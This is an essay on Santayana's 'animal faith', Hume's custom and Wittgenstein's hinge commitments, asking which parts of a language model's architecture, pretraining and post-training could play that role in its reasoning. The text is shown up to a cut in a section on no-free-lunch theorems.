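# What Plays the Role of Animal Faith in a Language Model's Reasoning

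## Animal faith, and how a language model is trained

The Spanish-born philosopher George Santayana (1863–1952) used the term "animal faith" for the trust in a world of things and events that every action presupposes and no argument supports. The idea belongs to an old problem about reasons. Someone who is asked why they believe a bridge will hold may point to the lorries that crossed it this morning. If asked why this morning's lorries are any guide to the afternoon, they will have to appeal to another belief, which invites the same question. The reasons either go on for ever, come round in a circle, or stop at something that has no reason behind it. People and other animals cross bridges without resolving this problem.

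Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce reasons too, often in long chains, and those chains also have to start somewhere. What, if anything, plays the role in a model that animal faith plays in an animal? One candidate is the bias that a model's design and training method give it before it has processed any text. Another is the set of expectations it acquires from an enormous amount of human writing, and a third is the character that its developer trains into it afterwards. It is also possible that nothing in a model plays this role. Comparing these answers requires knowing what role Santayana thought animal faith played and how a model is built and trained.

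### Doubt pushed to the end

In *Scepticism and Animal Faith*, Santayana (1923) carries questioning as far as it will go to find where it stops. He follows Descartes, who doubted everything in order to find one certainty to build on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Santayana* points out that this is ironic, because Santayana concludes that there is no such foundation.

Santayana starts by observing that someone who suspects a mistake about the facts already supposes that there are facts to be mistaken about. "Scepticism is accordingly a form of belief," he writes, and a critic can revise one dogma only by relying on a more elementary one not yet questioned.

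Santayana still goes on to doubt religion, because other peoples have different religions, then history, because historians give it plots and morals, and then natural science and personal memory. The sceptic認 regards the beliefs that there was a past, that there will be a future, and that the future will resemble the past as "gratuitous dogmas". Santayana calls the remaining position solipsism of the present moment. It leaves only a scene, with no assurance that anything came before it or that any lasting person is watching. He thinks this position is consistent but very hard to maintain, at least for long-lived creatures who have to deal with whatever comes next.

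Santayana doubts even that the present appearance exists, which many sceptics would accept. He uses "existing" to mean having a place among other things, with a before and an after, and being open to change. An appearance taken by itself shows none of this. A patch of yellow shows its colour but nothing about the lamp, the hour or the person looking. This is why he titled his seventh chapter "Nothing Given Exists". If an angel appears in the room, believing that he exists means believing, for instance, that he came in through the door and so was there before anyone saw him. Staring at the vision cannot establish that.

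The sceptic is left with what Santayana calls an essence, which is a character considered apart from whether anything in the world has it. EBSCO's *Scepticism and Animal Faith by George Santayana*, a reference guide to the book, explains the term with the example of a shade of yellow that a person sees on three occasions. The three experiences exist, but if the shade itself also existed, it would have gone in and out of existence three times, which would be strange.

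Whether the slogan is true depends largely on how "exists" is defined. A reader who uses the word more loosely, for anything present in any way, can reject the slogan without getting any fact wrong. But under either definition, an appearance, however vivid, does not prove anything beyond itself, and the rest of the argument needs only this more modest point.

### The way back

Santayana turns from scepticism to ordinary belief in a chapter called "The Watershed of Criticism". He pictures himself on a ridge between two valleys. One is complete scepticism, which he regards as sound and never retracts. The other is ordinary life, and no argument leads there. "I turn to an assumed world about me, because I have organs for turning," he writes, and he expects a future in much the same way, because he is wound up to go on. Belief in external things and in himself is "a faith not founded on reason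 but precipitated in action". He thinks this faith is compatible with the sceptic's finding that appearances prove nothing, because an animal's belief never relied on proof.

Santayana then restores beliefs in order of their evidence, not in the order infants acquire them. He asks what a person who had nothing but essences would have to add first. The first addition is the belief that this is the same essence as a moment ago. It seems small, but it relies on memory, and nobody can compare a memory directly with the past. When someone picks up a pebble twice, for example, a juggler may have swapped it in between. Santayana says he takes himself to remember his street, and not merely to imagine it, because he is ready to walk out into it.

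Santayana turns next to shock. When a clap of thunder breaks into a train of thought, feeling it as an interruption means assuming that something was already under way. He argues that a shock is, strictly, better evidence of the person shocked than of the thunder, because a perfectly indifferent spectator could watch the world shatter without surprise. The self that returns at this point is therefore much more than a series of thoughts: it is a living creature whose own leanings make some events welcome and others not.

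Belief in substance accompanies belief in the self. By "substance" Santayana means ordinary things, such as the wood of the tree he is felling or the man jumping out of the way. He writes that "no evidence can be adduced for it which does not presuppose it", because anyone who treats an appearance as evidence for a thing already believes in things. A philosopher who still wants a reason is following a professional habit, and the demand is unreasonable, since "there cannot be a reason for everything".

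Very little of this faith consists of accurate ideas. In the chapter "Knowledge Is Faith Mediated by Symbols", a child cries for the moon. The child's idea of the moon is badly wrong, but the outstretched arm settles which object the child wants. When the arm fails to reach it, the child learns something true about the moon, and in Santayana's view this is how science begins. One adult calls the moon a light, another a goddess, and an astronomer a satellite. They can disagree, and one of them can describe it better than the others, only because they all mean the same object. Experience doesn't correct the assumption that something is there to describe in the way it constantly corrects the descriptions.

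Santayana calls the most basic assumptions an "animal creed": that there is a world, that there is a future, that a search can succeed, and that "things seen can be eaten". He offers no guarantee for any of them and says he is sure they are often false.

Seiple (2023), in *On First Looking into Santayana's Scepticism*, recalls an exasperated anonymous reviewer who asked in 1923 why Santayana reasserted common sense so laboriously when he had no new justification for it. Seiple answers that Santayana used ultimate scepticism as a tool and never held it as a conviction. That seems right, but the reviewer was also right that Santayana gives no justification, and Santayana admits this. He writes that the sheer necessity of believing something "does not justify any belief in particular". Life goes on to bear out the animal's trust in many ways, but he calls that corroboration "only pragmatic,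 based on begging the question". Instead of a justification, he gives a description of where reasons run out. David Hume and Ludwig Wittgenstein also held that some commitments have no grounds, though they differed on which ones.

Santayana's passage about an imaginary horse may be the most useful one for anyone looking for animal faith in a machine. Spinoza had held that having the idea of a horse, with nothing to contradict it, is the same as believing that the horse exists. Santayana disagrees, because he thinks the idea becomes a belief only in someone who feels some impulse to ride the horse or get out of its way. Faith of this kind therefore shows in what a creature is ready to do, whether or not the creature can put it into words.

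The Stanford Encyclopedia article stresses that Santayana's inescapable beliefs are also relative to a body and a history, so an animal with a different past would find different things inescapable. A language model's past is very different from an animal's, and Santayana made discouraging remarks about minds roughly like that. He wrote of "a secondary mind fed on books", and of a parrot "who used human words without having human experience". He was describing bookish philosophers and real parrots, and how far his remarks apply to a program that has learned from text depends partly on what the learning consists of.

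### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text.

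Engineers choose a model's architecture, which specifies how many layers the calculation has, which numbers multiply which, and how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, a design in which the calculation at each position can draw directly on the tokens before it. Nobody chooses the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers used in the calculation. They start out random, and at that point the model produces gibberish.

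Pretraining, the first and largest stage, turns the gibberish into fluent text. The training program runs the model over web pages, books and computer code, and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then computes a penalty, the next-token loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred, and zero if it was completely confident in it. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in a rule that dropped cups fall or that Tuesday follows Monday. The steps lead towards weights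 that make such continuations probable because those weights give a lower loss.

Two of the candidates for the role of animal faith are present by the end of pretraining. The first is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. It is at work before the first token. Any finite body of text fits endlessly many rules for continuing it, so a learner with no preference among them could not generalise at all. In a language model, the preference comes from the architecture, the way the weights are initialised and the small steps of gradient descent, and some form of it persists through all later training. The second candidate is the model's learned expectations, which form during pretraining as the text shapes the weights.

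At this point the model continues documents, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as though the first had come from an exam paper. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn this text predictor into an assistant.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. People, or other models, write examples of good replies, and training continues on those examples with the same next-token loss as before. This works well for teaching the form of an answer, but it can only teach replies that someone has written. Judging replies is easier than writing them, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the replies people are likely to prefer. The language model then writes new replies,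 the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much from the version it started from.

A program can grade some tasks without human judgement, for example by checking whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, the model makes many attempts, typically writing out its working, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the long step-by-step reasoning in recent models comes from this training. The check usually applies to the result, so the reward can favour reasoning that works even though no one has judged whether its starting points were sound.

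The third candidate, character, enters in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, described an early version of the process in 2024. According to its *Claude's Character*, Claude 3 was the first of these models to receive "character training" during post-training. Willison (2024) reproduced the recipe. Claude generates messages that touch on a chosen trait, such as questions about its values, writes several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. The rankings then train a preference model, which plays the same role as the reward model in RLHF but requires far less human labour, though people still construct and adjust the traits by hand. Anthropic has since written a long document on the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*,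 calls the document a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour, but concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

The stages of training overlap in practice. Developers may include question-and-answer material late in pretraining, and the web pages a new model learns from now contain many conversations with older models. Some of what looks like character may therefore have been learned in pretraining, as an expectation about how assistants respond.

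### Holding in conversation and holding under training

An argument that changes a person's mind also changes their brain, but an ordinary conversation with a language model doesn't change its weights. The user's messages become part of the input and change the probabilities for the next reply, and a new conversation starts from the same weights (some products store notes about a user, but these also enter the model as text). Only further training changes the weights. A commitment in a model can therefore hold or fail in two quite different ways, in response to the text of a conversation or under further training.

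A commitment is stable in conversation if it holds when someone questions it or argues against it while the weights stay fixed. For example, a pupil asks a chatbot for seven times eight and gets 56. The pupil replies that the teacher said 54, then that the textbook gives 54 too, then that everybody in the class agrees. If the chatbot's arithmetic is stable in this sense, it still answers 56 at the end instead of apologising at some point and switching to 54.

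A commitment is stable under training if it holds when further optimisation changes the model's weights. Suppose a model readily admits when it does not know something, and a furniture shop fine-tunes it on ten thousand old customer-service replies, all brisk and confident. Nobody has argued against admitting ignorance, but the training may still weaken the model's commitment to doing so. The commitment is stable if the model still admits ignorance when a customer asks about a sofa the shop has never stocked.

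Stability under argument and stability under further training don't guarantee each other. A model could hold a commitment against every argument a user can think of and lose it in an afternoon of fine-tuning. It could also give way to mild pressure in every chat and still open with the same answer after months of retraining. Santayana had no need to separate the two, since an animal's experience is always reshaping the animal, but his text touches on both. He says that faith in substance does not come from "external pressure, through evidence or argument", which concerns debate. His example of the child who reaches for the moon and misses is closer to training, because the child reacts differently afterward.

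Here, a model "believes" a claim if it asserts the claim, relies on it and infers from it, though many people would rather keep the word for creatures with minds. For example, a model may say when asked that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. When it plans a meal for a mountain hut, it may also rely on this claim by allowing longer for the pasta, and infer from it that a pressure cooker would help. When a model does all three, "belief" is a convenient word for the pattern, which is similar to Santayana's test of the horse. A model can also do one without the others. When it plays a flat-earther in a story, it asserts that the earth is flat, but it may still plan a flight on the assumption that the earth is round.

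Developers already use the word "belief" in much this way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that faulty training may leave a model with "mistaken beliefs or flawed values", possibly without the model being aware of them. The working sense leaves open whether a language model is aware of anything, or has a mind at all.

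## Hume and Wittgenstein on commitments that have no grounds

Santayana thought nobody has a reason to treat this morning's lorries as a guide to the afternoon. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) had tried to prove this nearly two centuries earlier by examining every kind of reason anyone could give, and he had a theory of what people rely on instead. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian who taught at Cambridge, returned to such beliefs in his last notebooks, where he wrote less about what causes them than about how all other beliefs depend on them.

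### The argument about the billiard balls

Hume first made this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which readers complained was obscure. In 1740 he published an anonymous summary, *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, in which he refers to himself as "our author" and follows one argument from beginning to end. He expanded the argument in the fourth section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

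Anyone who watches one billiard ball roll towards another expects the second ball to move when the first hits it. Hume asks what supports that expectation. He picks such an ordinary case because he thinks all reasoning about facts beyond the present scene has the same form. A historian who infers a battle from a letter reasons from effect to cause, and a cook who sees a lit burner and expects the pan to get hot reasons from cause to effect.

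When Hume examines the collision, he finds only that the balls touch, that the first moves before the second, and that similar balls have always behaved the same way. He finds nothing in the first ball from which the motion of the second follows. He imagines Adam, newly created with a perfect adult intellect and no experience. Adam could study the rolling ball for as long as he liked, but until he had watched some collisions, he would have no idea what it would do to the other one. For all he could tell, both might stop dead or fly upward.

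But past collisions help Adam only if future ones will be like them. To justify relying on the past, he has to support the supposition that nature will go on in the same way, and Hume allows two kinds of argument for it.

A demonstrative argument is a proof of the kind found in geometry, where denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. No such proof is available here, because anyone can conceive without contradiction that billiard balls will start passing through one another tomorrow. That would be astonishing, but whatever we can coherently conceive is possible in the sense that matters for a proof, and "What is possible can never be demonstrated to be false".

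A probable argument relies on experience and claims only that something is likely. The obvious one is that nature has been regular so far and so will probably stay regular. Hume replies that this uses the past as a guide to the future, which is what Adam was trying to justify. Every probable argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, so none can establish it. He concludes that we take it "for granted without any proof".

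Regularity has an excellent record, but using that record to justify relying on regularity makes the method support itself. A gambler who believes that luck always reverses can defend his method just as well by his own reasoning. It has failed him every night for a year, and he takes this as a sign that it's about to start working. If self-support isn't good enough for the gambler, it's hard to see why it should be good enough for Adam.

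Claiming only that an outcome is likely, rather than certain, doesn't help either. Hume argues that past collisions don't make any outcome even slightly more likely unless we already suppose that the future will resemble the past. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that the ball might do something unexpected this time. To resist him, someone has to find a third kind of argument or explain why this circularity is harmless, and philosophers have tried both.

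Hume never suggests that people should stop making such inferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he accepts that we make them and asks what they are based on. Scholars disagree about what he meant by "reason" when he denied that it is the basis. A footnote in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* records that some take him to mean a standard that only strict deduction could meet, while others think he means the reasoning faculty that people actually have. On the first reading, he shows that our expectations fall short of an ideal, which may not trouble many people. On the second, he claims that reasoning doesn't cause these expectations. The second reading is more useful for asking what plays the same role in a machine, and it fits Hume's next step, which is to propose a different cause.

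### Custom

Hume calls this cause custom, or habit, and writes, "'Tis not, therefore, reason, which is the guide of life, but custom." When one kind of event has regularly followed another, perceiving the first leads the mind to expect the second. A billiard player who sees one ball approaching another already expects the second to roll away. He doesn't deduce this from the thought that nature is uniform. The supposition that the future will resemble the past describes what his mind does, though he may never have had the thought himself.

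Someone watching the first ball can also imagine the second one turning into a pigeon without believing that it will. Custom has to explain the difference, so Hume asks what belief adds to imagination. He argues that it doesn't add another idea, such as a label reading "real". A person can imagine an event in full detail, with its time and place, without believing it, and believing it wouldn't add any detail. People can also combine ideas as they please, so if belief were just another idea, they could attach it to anything and believe whatever they liked.

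Hume answers that belief is a different way of conceiving the same thing. He calls the believed idea livelier, firmer or more intense, and admits that words can't really capture the feeling. As further evidence, he describes a struck ball that may be rolling or skimming along the table. A rolling ball will carry on after a collision, but a skimming one may stop. The spectator can't tell which it is and expects what usually happens. He has both outcomes in mind but believes in only one, so the difference must lie in how he conceives them.

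Defining belief by its liveliness is probably the weakest part of Hume's theory. A horror film is livelier than the belief that Norway has a king, yet viewers don't believe in the monster. But Hume also says that a believed idea has "a more forcible effect on the mind" than a fiction, and that poetry never moves us as real events do. This comes close to Santayana's test of the horse, which treats belief as readiness to ride or jump aside. Effects are also easier to use as a test than liveliness, because an outsider can observe them but can't observe how an idea feels.

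### The porter and the greyhound

Hume finds it harder to explain the belief that things go on existing when nobody perceives them. In "Of scepticism with regard to the senses", a later section of the *Treatise*, he writes that we may ask what causes this belief, but "'tis in vain to ask, Whether there be body or not", because we are by nature unable to choose whether to believe it.

Hume considers three possible causes of our belief that objects continue to exist when we don't perceive them. The senses can't be the cause, because they would have to perceive objects while not perceiving them. Philosophical argument can't be the cause either, since children and peasants hold the belief without having heard the arguments. That leaves the imagination, which works on two features of experience. The first is constancy. When Hume shuts his eyes and opens them again, he finds the mountains, the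 houses and his bed just as they were. The second is coherence. When he returns to his room after an hour, the fire has burned low, just as it does when he stays to watch it.

Hume describes sitting by that fire with his back to the rest of the house. He hears a sound like a door opening, and a porter comes in with a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away. Hume has only ever known that sound to come from a door, so he supposes that the door he can't see is still there. He supposes the stairs are still there too, because the porter couldn't have reached the room without them. To explain how the letter reached him, he also supposes that there is a sea and a continent between him and his friend, with posts and ferries to carry it.

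Hume sees that custom alone can't explain his belief that the door is always there. A habit can't be more regular than the experiences that formed it, and his experience of the door is full of gaps, since he loses sight of it whenever he turns his head. His belief therefore credits the world with more regularity than he has ever perceived. To explain this, he adds a tendency of the imagination to keep going in the direction it has started, like a galley that glides on after the rowers have stopped. He then concedes that this principle is too weak to support the belief on its own. Even in Hume's account, then, our reasoning rests partly on a drive to complete the pattern, as well as on counting how often one thing has followed another.

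In *Of the Reason of Animals*, from the *Enquiry*, Hume tests his theory on animals. A horse learns how high it can jump and doesn't attempt more. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to the younger dogs and waits where the hare is likely to double back. Hume argues that these animals learn from experience and can't be doing it by argument. If there were an argument showing that nature is uniform, it would be so difficult that a philosophical genius could barely find it, and animals and children couldn't find it at all. Philosophers don't use one in ordinary life either. Custom explains all of these cases, which makes it a better explanation than one that covers only philosophers.

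The corresponding section of the *Treatise*, also called *Of the reason of animals*, turns this into a general rule. Hume argues that because animals behave much as we do, we should suppose that their behavior has similar causes, and we should reject any theory of a mental operation we share with them if it is too subtle to apply to a dog. He ends by calling reason "a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls". It arises from experience, but he doesn't think anyone can explain why experience has this effect, any more than why a bird knows how to build a nest.

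Hume's inference from similar behaviour to similar causes is weaker for language models than for animals, so there is less reason to extend his rule to them. Language models also behave as we do in many respects, but pretraining, unlike the breeding of greyhounds, adjusts a model specifically so that its output resembles what people write. The resemblance would be there whether or not the causes were alike. Hume's warning against assuming that a creature that learns from experience must have a theory of why learning from experience works still applies.

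In a note to the *Enquiry*, Hume lists reasons why some people reason better than others. One is that, once we trust human testimony, books and conversation greatly enlarge our experience. He also says that long experience of regular events gives people a general habit of transferring the known to the unknown, after which a single careful experiment may be enough to reason from. Custom, which begins as a simple response to repetition, can therefore come to support reasoning much more like that of science.

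### Hinges

In 1939 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore offered a proof of an external world that consisted largely of holding up his hands. He admitted he couldn't prove they were hands, but insisted he knew it anyway. Wittgenstein wrote notes on this claim on and off from 1949 until his death in 1951, and his editors later published them as *On Certainty*.

Wittgenstein agreed that Moore was certain he had two hands, but denied that he knew it. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), explain that Wittgenstein regarded knowing as an achievement. Someone who knows a thing can say how they found it out. A man who wakes up in hospital after an explosion may look under the bandages and find out that he still has two hands. Moore hadn't found out that he had hands, and any evidence he could have cited would have been no more certain than the fact that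 he had them.

In §341 Wittgenstein suggests that we can ask questions and have doubts only because we leave certain propositions undoubted, much as a door can swing only because its hinges are fixed to the frame. A geologist may doubt a reading that dates a fossil to ninety million years ago and send the sample to another laboratory. But if she seriously wondered whether the whole earth had come into existence last week, no laboratory could help her, because the rock, the instruments and the laboratory's records would all be in question too. *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology* (Coliva, 2020) makes the same point about geological evidence in general, which can bear on the earth's age only for people who already take for granted that the earth has existed for a very long time.

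Wittgenstein thought that leaving some things undoubted is part of what investigating consists of, and that a geologist with unlimited time would still have to do it. He denies in §343 that we make assumptions only because we can't check everything: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Doubting also requires leaving some things undoubted. Someone who tries to doubt whether this is a hand has to rely on the meaning of the word "hand", and if they doubted that too, they could no longer state their doubt. Santayana similarly remarked that scepticism is a form of belief, but he considered complete scepticism consistent and merely very hard to maintain. Wittgenstein drew the stronger conclusion that "A doubt that doubted everything would not be a doubt."

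*On Certainty* contains about three hundred examples of basic certainties, by Moyal-Sharrock's count. Some are sums, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Others are facts about one's own life, such as never having been to Bulgaria, or facts that everybody at a given time takes for granted, such as that trains normally arrive in railway stations. She calls others universal, such as that trees don't gradually change into people. Most of these certainties would never occur to anyone as beliefs until a philosopher brought them up.

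Wittgenstein says in §144 that a certainty of this kind is "held fast by what lies around it", not by being obvious in itself. He later compares it to a foundation wall that the whole house carries. For example, a man's certainty about his own name doesn't rest on any single document. It fits with his passport, his letters, and what his mother and everyone else have called him, and if he turned out to be wrong about it, he would no longer know what to make of any of these.

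This is why some surprises do more damage than others. In §613 Wittgenstein supposes that a kettle of water over a flame freezes instead of boiling. He would be amazed, but would assume an unknown factor and perhaps leave it to the physicists. He then imagines doubting whether the man in front of him is the friend he has known for years. That doubt would "drag everything with it and plunge it into chaos". If he can be wrong about this, he can't trust his eyes or his memory, and he would need both to investigate.

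Hinges can nevertheless change. In §§96–99 Wittgenstein compares our picture of the world to a river. Some propositions have hardened and serve as a channel for others that still flow, but over time hard ones can become fluid and fluid ones can harden. The bed shifts much more slowly than the water, though there is no sharp line between them. The bank is partly hard rock, which doesn't change, and partly sand, which does. His own example that nobody had ever been on the moon turned out to belong with the sand. He could treat it as beyond doubt in 1950, but within twenty years it was false.

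Moyal-Sharrock denies that the moon landing falsified the hinge. She thinks hinges work like rules, and people drop a rule when it becomes pointless, even if a discovery prompts them to. This seems right about the role the sentence used to play, but strained as a description of July 1969, when many people learned that something they had thought impossible was possible. Perhaps evidence can count against a hinge, but usually only after much else has changed around it. Decades of rocketry had already weakened this one by the time the astronauts landed.

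People rarely learn their hinges one at a time. In §143 Wittgenstein describes a child who is told that somebody climbed a certain mountain many years ago. The child doesn't ask whether the mountain existed then, and nobody says that it did, but the child accepts this along with the story. It learns only much later that some informants are reliable and others aren't. People acquire a whole picture of the world this way, as a by-product of being told other things. Wittgenstein calls his own picture "the inherited background against which I distinguish between true and false", and says he didn't get it by satisfying himself that it was correct.

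Wittgenstein repeatedly says that what lies at the bottom is something people do, rather than a very deep opinion. In §204 he writes that giving grounds ends in "our acting", which lies at the bottom of the language-game, and not in a proposition whose truth we simply see. ("Language-game" is his term for an activity in which words have a use, such as giving orders or measuring a table.) He takes hold of his towel, for example, without first wondering whether it's there. In §359 he wants to regard this sort of certainty as beyond being justified or unjustified, "as it were, as something animal", and in §475 he proposes to look at a human being as a primitive creature that has instinct but doesn't reason.

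### Are hinges propositions?

Wittgenstein left these remarks unedited, and philosophers disagree about what he thought a hinge was. He describes hinges in one passage as propositions exempt from doubt, in another as rules, and elsewhere as ways of acting, and it isn't clear that one thing can be all three.

Moyal-Sharrock holds that hinges are ways of acting, not propositions. Her central argument goes back to the regress of reasons. A proposition can be true or false, so it always makes sense to ask for a reason to think it true. If the regress ended in a proposition, we could ask for a reason again. It can end in reaching for a towel, because that action isn't true or false. When we put a hinge into words in philosophy, we are stating a rule for how to go on, as a chess player might say that bishops move diagonally. In ordinary life the words would be out of place. If someone with a sore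 hand held it out to a doctor and said "This is a hand", the doctor would wonder whether something else was wrong with them.

The difficulty is that the same words can express a truth on other occasions. Moyal-Sharrock answers that a sentence's status depends on its use. Suppose someone setting a burglar alarm in the next room calls out to her to keep still. When she shouts back "I am not moving", she gives that person information. It isn't information for her, since she didn't have to check. She thinks one sentence can do both jobs, but never both for the same person at the same time.

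Coliva replies that hinges are propositions that also function as rules. She compares them to the pictures that come with a chest of drawers, which show the finished chest and also guide the person putting it together. Similarly, "The earth has existed for a very long time" describes the world and also serves as a rule for what a geologist can count as evidence. Coliva adds that Moyal-Sharrock's extreme view hasn't won general agreement, even among philosophers who share most of her interpretation.

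Duncan Pritchard, who wrote the other half of the book with Moyal-Sharrock, also thinks that a hinge commitment has a proposition as its content, but he says the particular proposition matters less than the kind of certainty we have in it. He believes we have a single overarching certainty, the "über hinge commitment", in our picture of the world as a whole. Commitments about one's hands or one's name are the forms it takes on particular occasions. This lets him shorten the list of hinges. He takes the kettle case to show that not everything we're sure of is a hinge, because we learned from experience that water boils, and being wrong about it would not undermine the rest of the picture.

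Genia Schönbaumsfeld objects to calling hinges certainties, or attitudes of any kind. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard report her view as being that a person in ordinary circumstances has no attitude towards their hands and just uses them. Moyal-Sharrock answers that this defines "attitude" too intellectually, and that relying on something without thinking about it is also an attitude. They agree about what the person does, so it may not matter much whether we call it an attitude.

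Schroeder (2024), in *Farewell to Hinge Propositions*, raises a more serious objection. He thinks Moore's truisms are ordinary claims about the world that could turn out to be wrong, however sure of them we are. The moon is a good example. In his view, the standards of rationality that make us count such claims as certain under normal circumstances are what is fundamental. He also points out that *On Certainty* contains passages for and against each of the main claims about hinges, so quotation alone won't settle the dispute. His view brings Wittgenstein nearer to Hume, because it traces hundreds of particular certainties to something much more general.

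The dispute affects how a researcher should look for hinges in a language model. If hinges are propositions, the researcher can write them down and ask the model whether they are true. If Moyal-Sharrock is right, the model's answer is poor evidence, because a hinge shows in how a speaker deals with everything else. But even Pritchard, who thinks hinges are propositions, says our actions show our commitment to them. It therefore seems safest to look at what the model does with a claim when the claim isn't the topic. For example, a model planning a trip to Rome for next spring doesn't mention that Rome will still be there, and it would be odd if it did.

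### A habit and a picture of the world

Hume and Wittgenstein have enough in common that P. F. Strawson later treated them as allies. Hume could have written the passage in the *Philosophical Investigations*, quoted by Moyal-Sharrock, where Wittgenstein considers the certainty that fire will burn him and asks, "Or is the previous experience the cause of my certainty, not its ground?" Both also compare us to animals. Wittgenstein remarks that a squirrel doesn't infer by induction that it will need its stores again next winter, and that we need a law of induction no more than the squirrel does.

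But Hume and Wittgenstein focus on different things. Hume's custom has almost no content, because it leads from repeated experience to expectation without specifying what anyone will come to expect. Hume describes a dog whose master beats it after one signal for a while and then after another. The dog learns to fear the first signal and then to fear the second instead, and the same habit-forming mechanism produces both expectations. Even the tendency to complete a pattern, which Hume needs to explain the belief in lasting objects, doesn't include beliefs about particular things such as doors or porters.

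On most readings, Wittgenstein's hinges have a great deal of content. They concern the age of the earth, the moon, one's own name and what trees do. People acquire them by growing up among others and listening to what they say, and the hinges stay fixed because so much else fits around them. None of them has to be a general principle from which the rest follow. Someone brought up elsewhere could have a partly different set.

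The contrast isn't complete, because Wittgenstein also appeals to instinct, and Hume thinks that custom also fills a mind with particular beliefs that soon become second nature. The habit and the picture would be hard to separate in a human being, since nobody can raise the same child twice. But engineers can do something similar with language models by training the same architecture in the same way on two sets of text, such as ordinary text and text with every mention of the past before 1900 removed. Whatever the two models share because of their design is a candidate for the role that Hume gave to custom, while the differences in what they take for granted are closer to Wittgenstein's riverbed. A model could have the habit without much of the picture, or the reverse, so finding one wouldn't show that it had both.

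### Four marks

Despite their differences, Hume and Wittgenstein both describe commitments with four features. The commitments have no grounds, other reasoning presupposes them, they show in action, and people keep them even when they can't answer a challenge to them. None of these features is defined in terms of feelings or consciousness, so researchers can look for them in a model without first settling whether it has a mind.

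A commitment is ungrounded if it doesn't rest on reasons, though it nearly always has causes. The greyhound's expectations come from many earlier hares, and the child took in the belief about the mountain along with a story, but neither has an argument. A commitment can therefore have a complete causal explanation and still be ungrounded. Tracing a model's tendency to particular documents in its training data would explain how the tendency got there, but would leave open whether the model has any reason for it. Being able to produce an argument on request doesn't show that a commitment has a ground either. Moore's students could presumably have given several arguments for the existence of hands, but none of them had acquired the belief that way.

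Other reasoning presupposes a commitment if that reasoning would lose its force without it. Hume's supposition about the future clearly has this mark, because every argument from experience relies on it. Geology relies on the age of the earth in the same way. This mark excludes many mere habits. A man who always puts on his left shoe first has no reason for it, shows it in action every morning, and may well continue when asked to justify it, but nothing else he thinks depends on it. Commitments can have this mark to different degrees, as Wittgenstein's examples of the kettle and the old friend illustrate, so it will often be useful to ask how much of a model's reasoning would go wrong without a given commitment.

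A commitment shows in action when it affects what its holder does without anyone raising the subject. Hume distinguishes belief from fiction partly by belief's effects, and Wittgenstein gives the example of taking hold of his towel without doubting. For a model that only writes text, the relevant actions are what it writes and the steps it takes in a task. If a model says, when asked, that objects stay where people leave them, but then writes a story in which a character's keys move from the kitchen to the car for no reason, it has answered correctly without showing the commitment.

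The fourth mark is the most likely to mislead. Hume says the sceptic "still continues to reason and believe" although he can't defend his reason by reason. Pritchard similarly observes that realising hinges are groundless doesn't weaken our certainty in them, and that we go on acting with complete conviction. He uses this to distinguish hinges from the kind of belief that can amount to knowledge, which a person can't keep while recognising that they have no rational basis for it. So someone who learns that their only source for a rumour made it up should stop believing it, but someone who learns that they have no argument for the uniformity of nature will still expect a heated kettle to boil.

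This kind of persistence differs from stubbornness because the sceptic asks for a justification that nobody has, and offers no evidence that the commitment is false. A man who still insists that he has two hands after a surgeon has shown him the X-ray is ignoring evidence, so his insistence isn't a hinge. A model that ignored every correction would be faulty in the same way. Persistence is also a mark of a hinge only if the model has registered the challenge. The best evidence would be a model that could state the sceptic's argument accurately, admit that it had no answer, and then go on using the commitment in its next piece of work, as Hume did.

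None of the four marks requires a commitment to be permanent. Wittgenstein's certainty that no one had been to the moon was once as firm as most others, and Hume's dog changes its expectations whenever its master changes the signal. In a model, the fourth mark requires only stability in conversation, so a commitment could have all four marks and still change under training.

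## The view that it is the bias built into architecture and training

The view closest to Hume's is that a language model's inductive bias, which comes from its design and training method, plays the role of animal faith. This bias leads the model to generalise from its data, as custom leads a greyhound to generalise from experience. The case for this view is mostly arithmetic, because counting the generalisations that fit a set of data shows that the data don't determine which one to choose.

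### Six bad breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule for predicting taste classifies each kind as tasty or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

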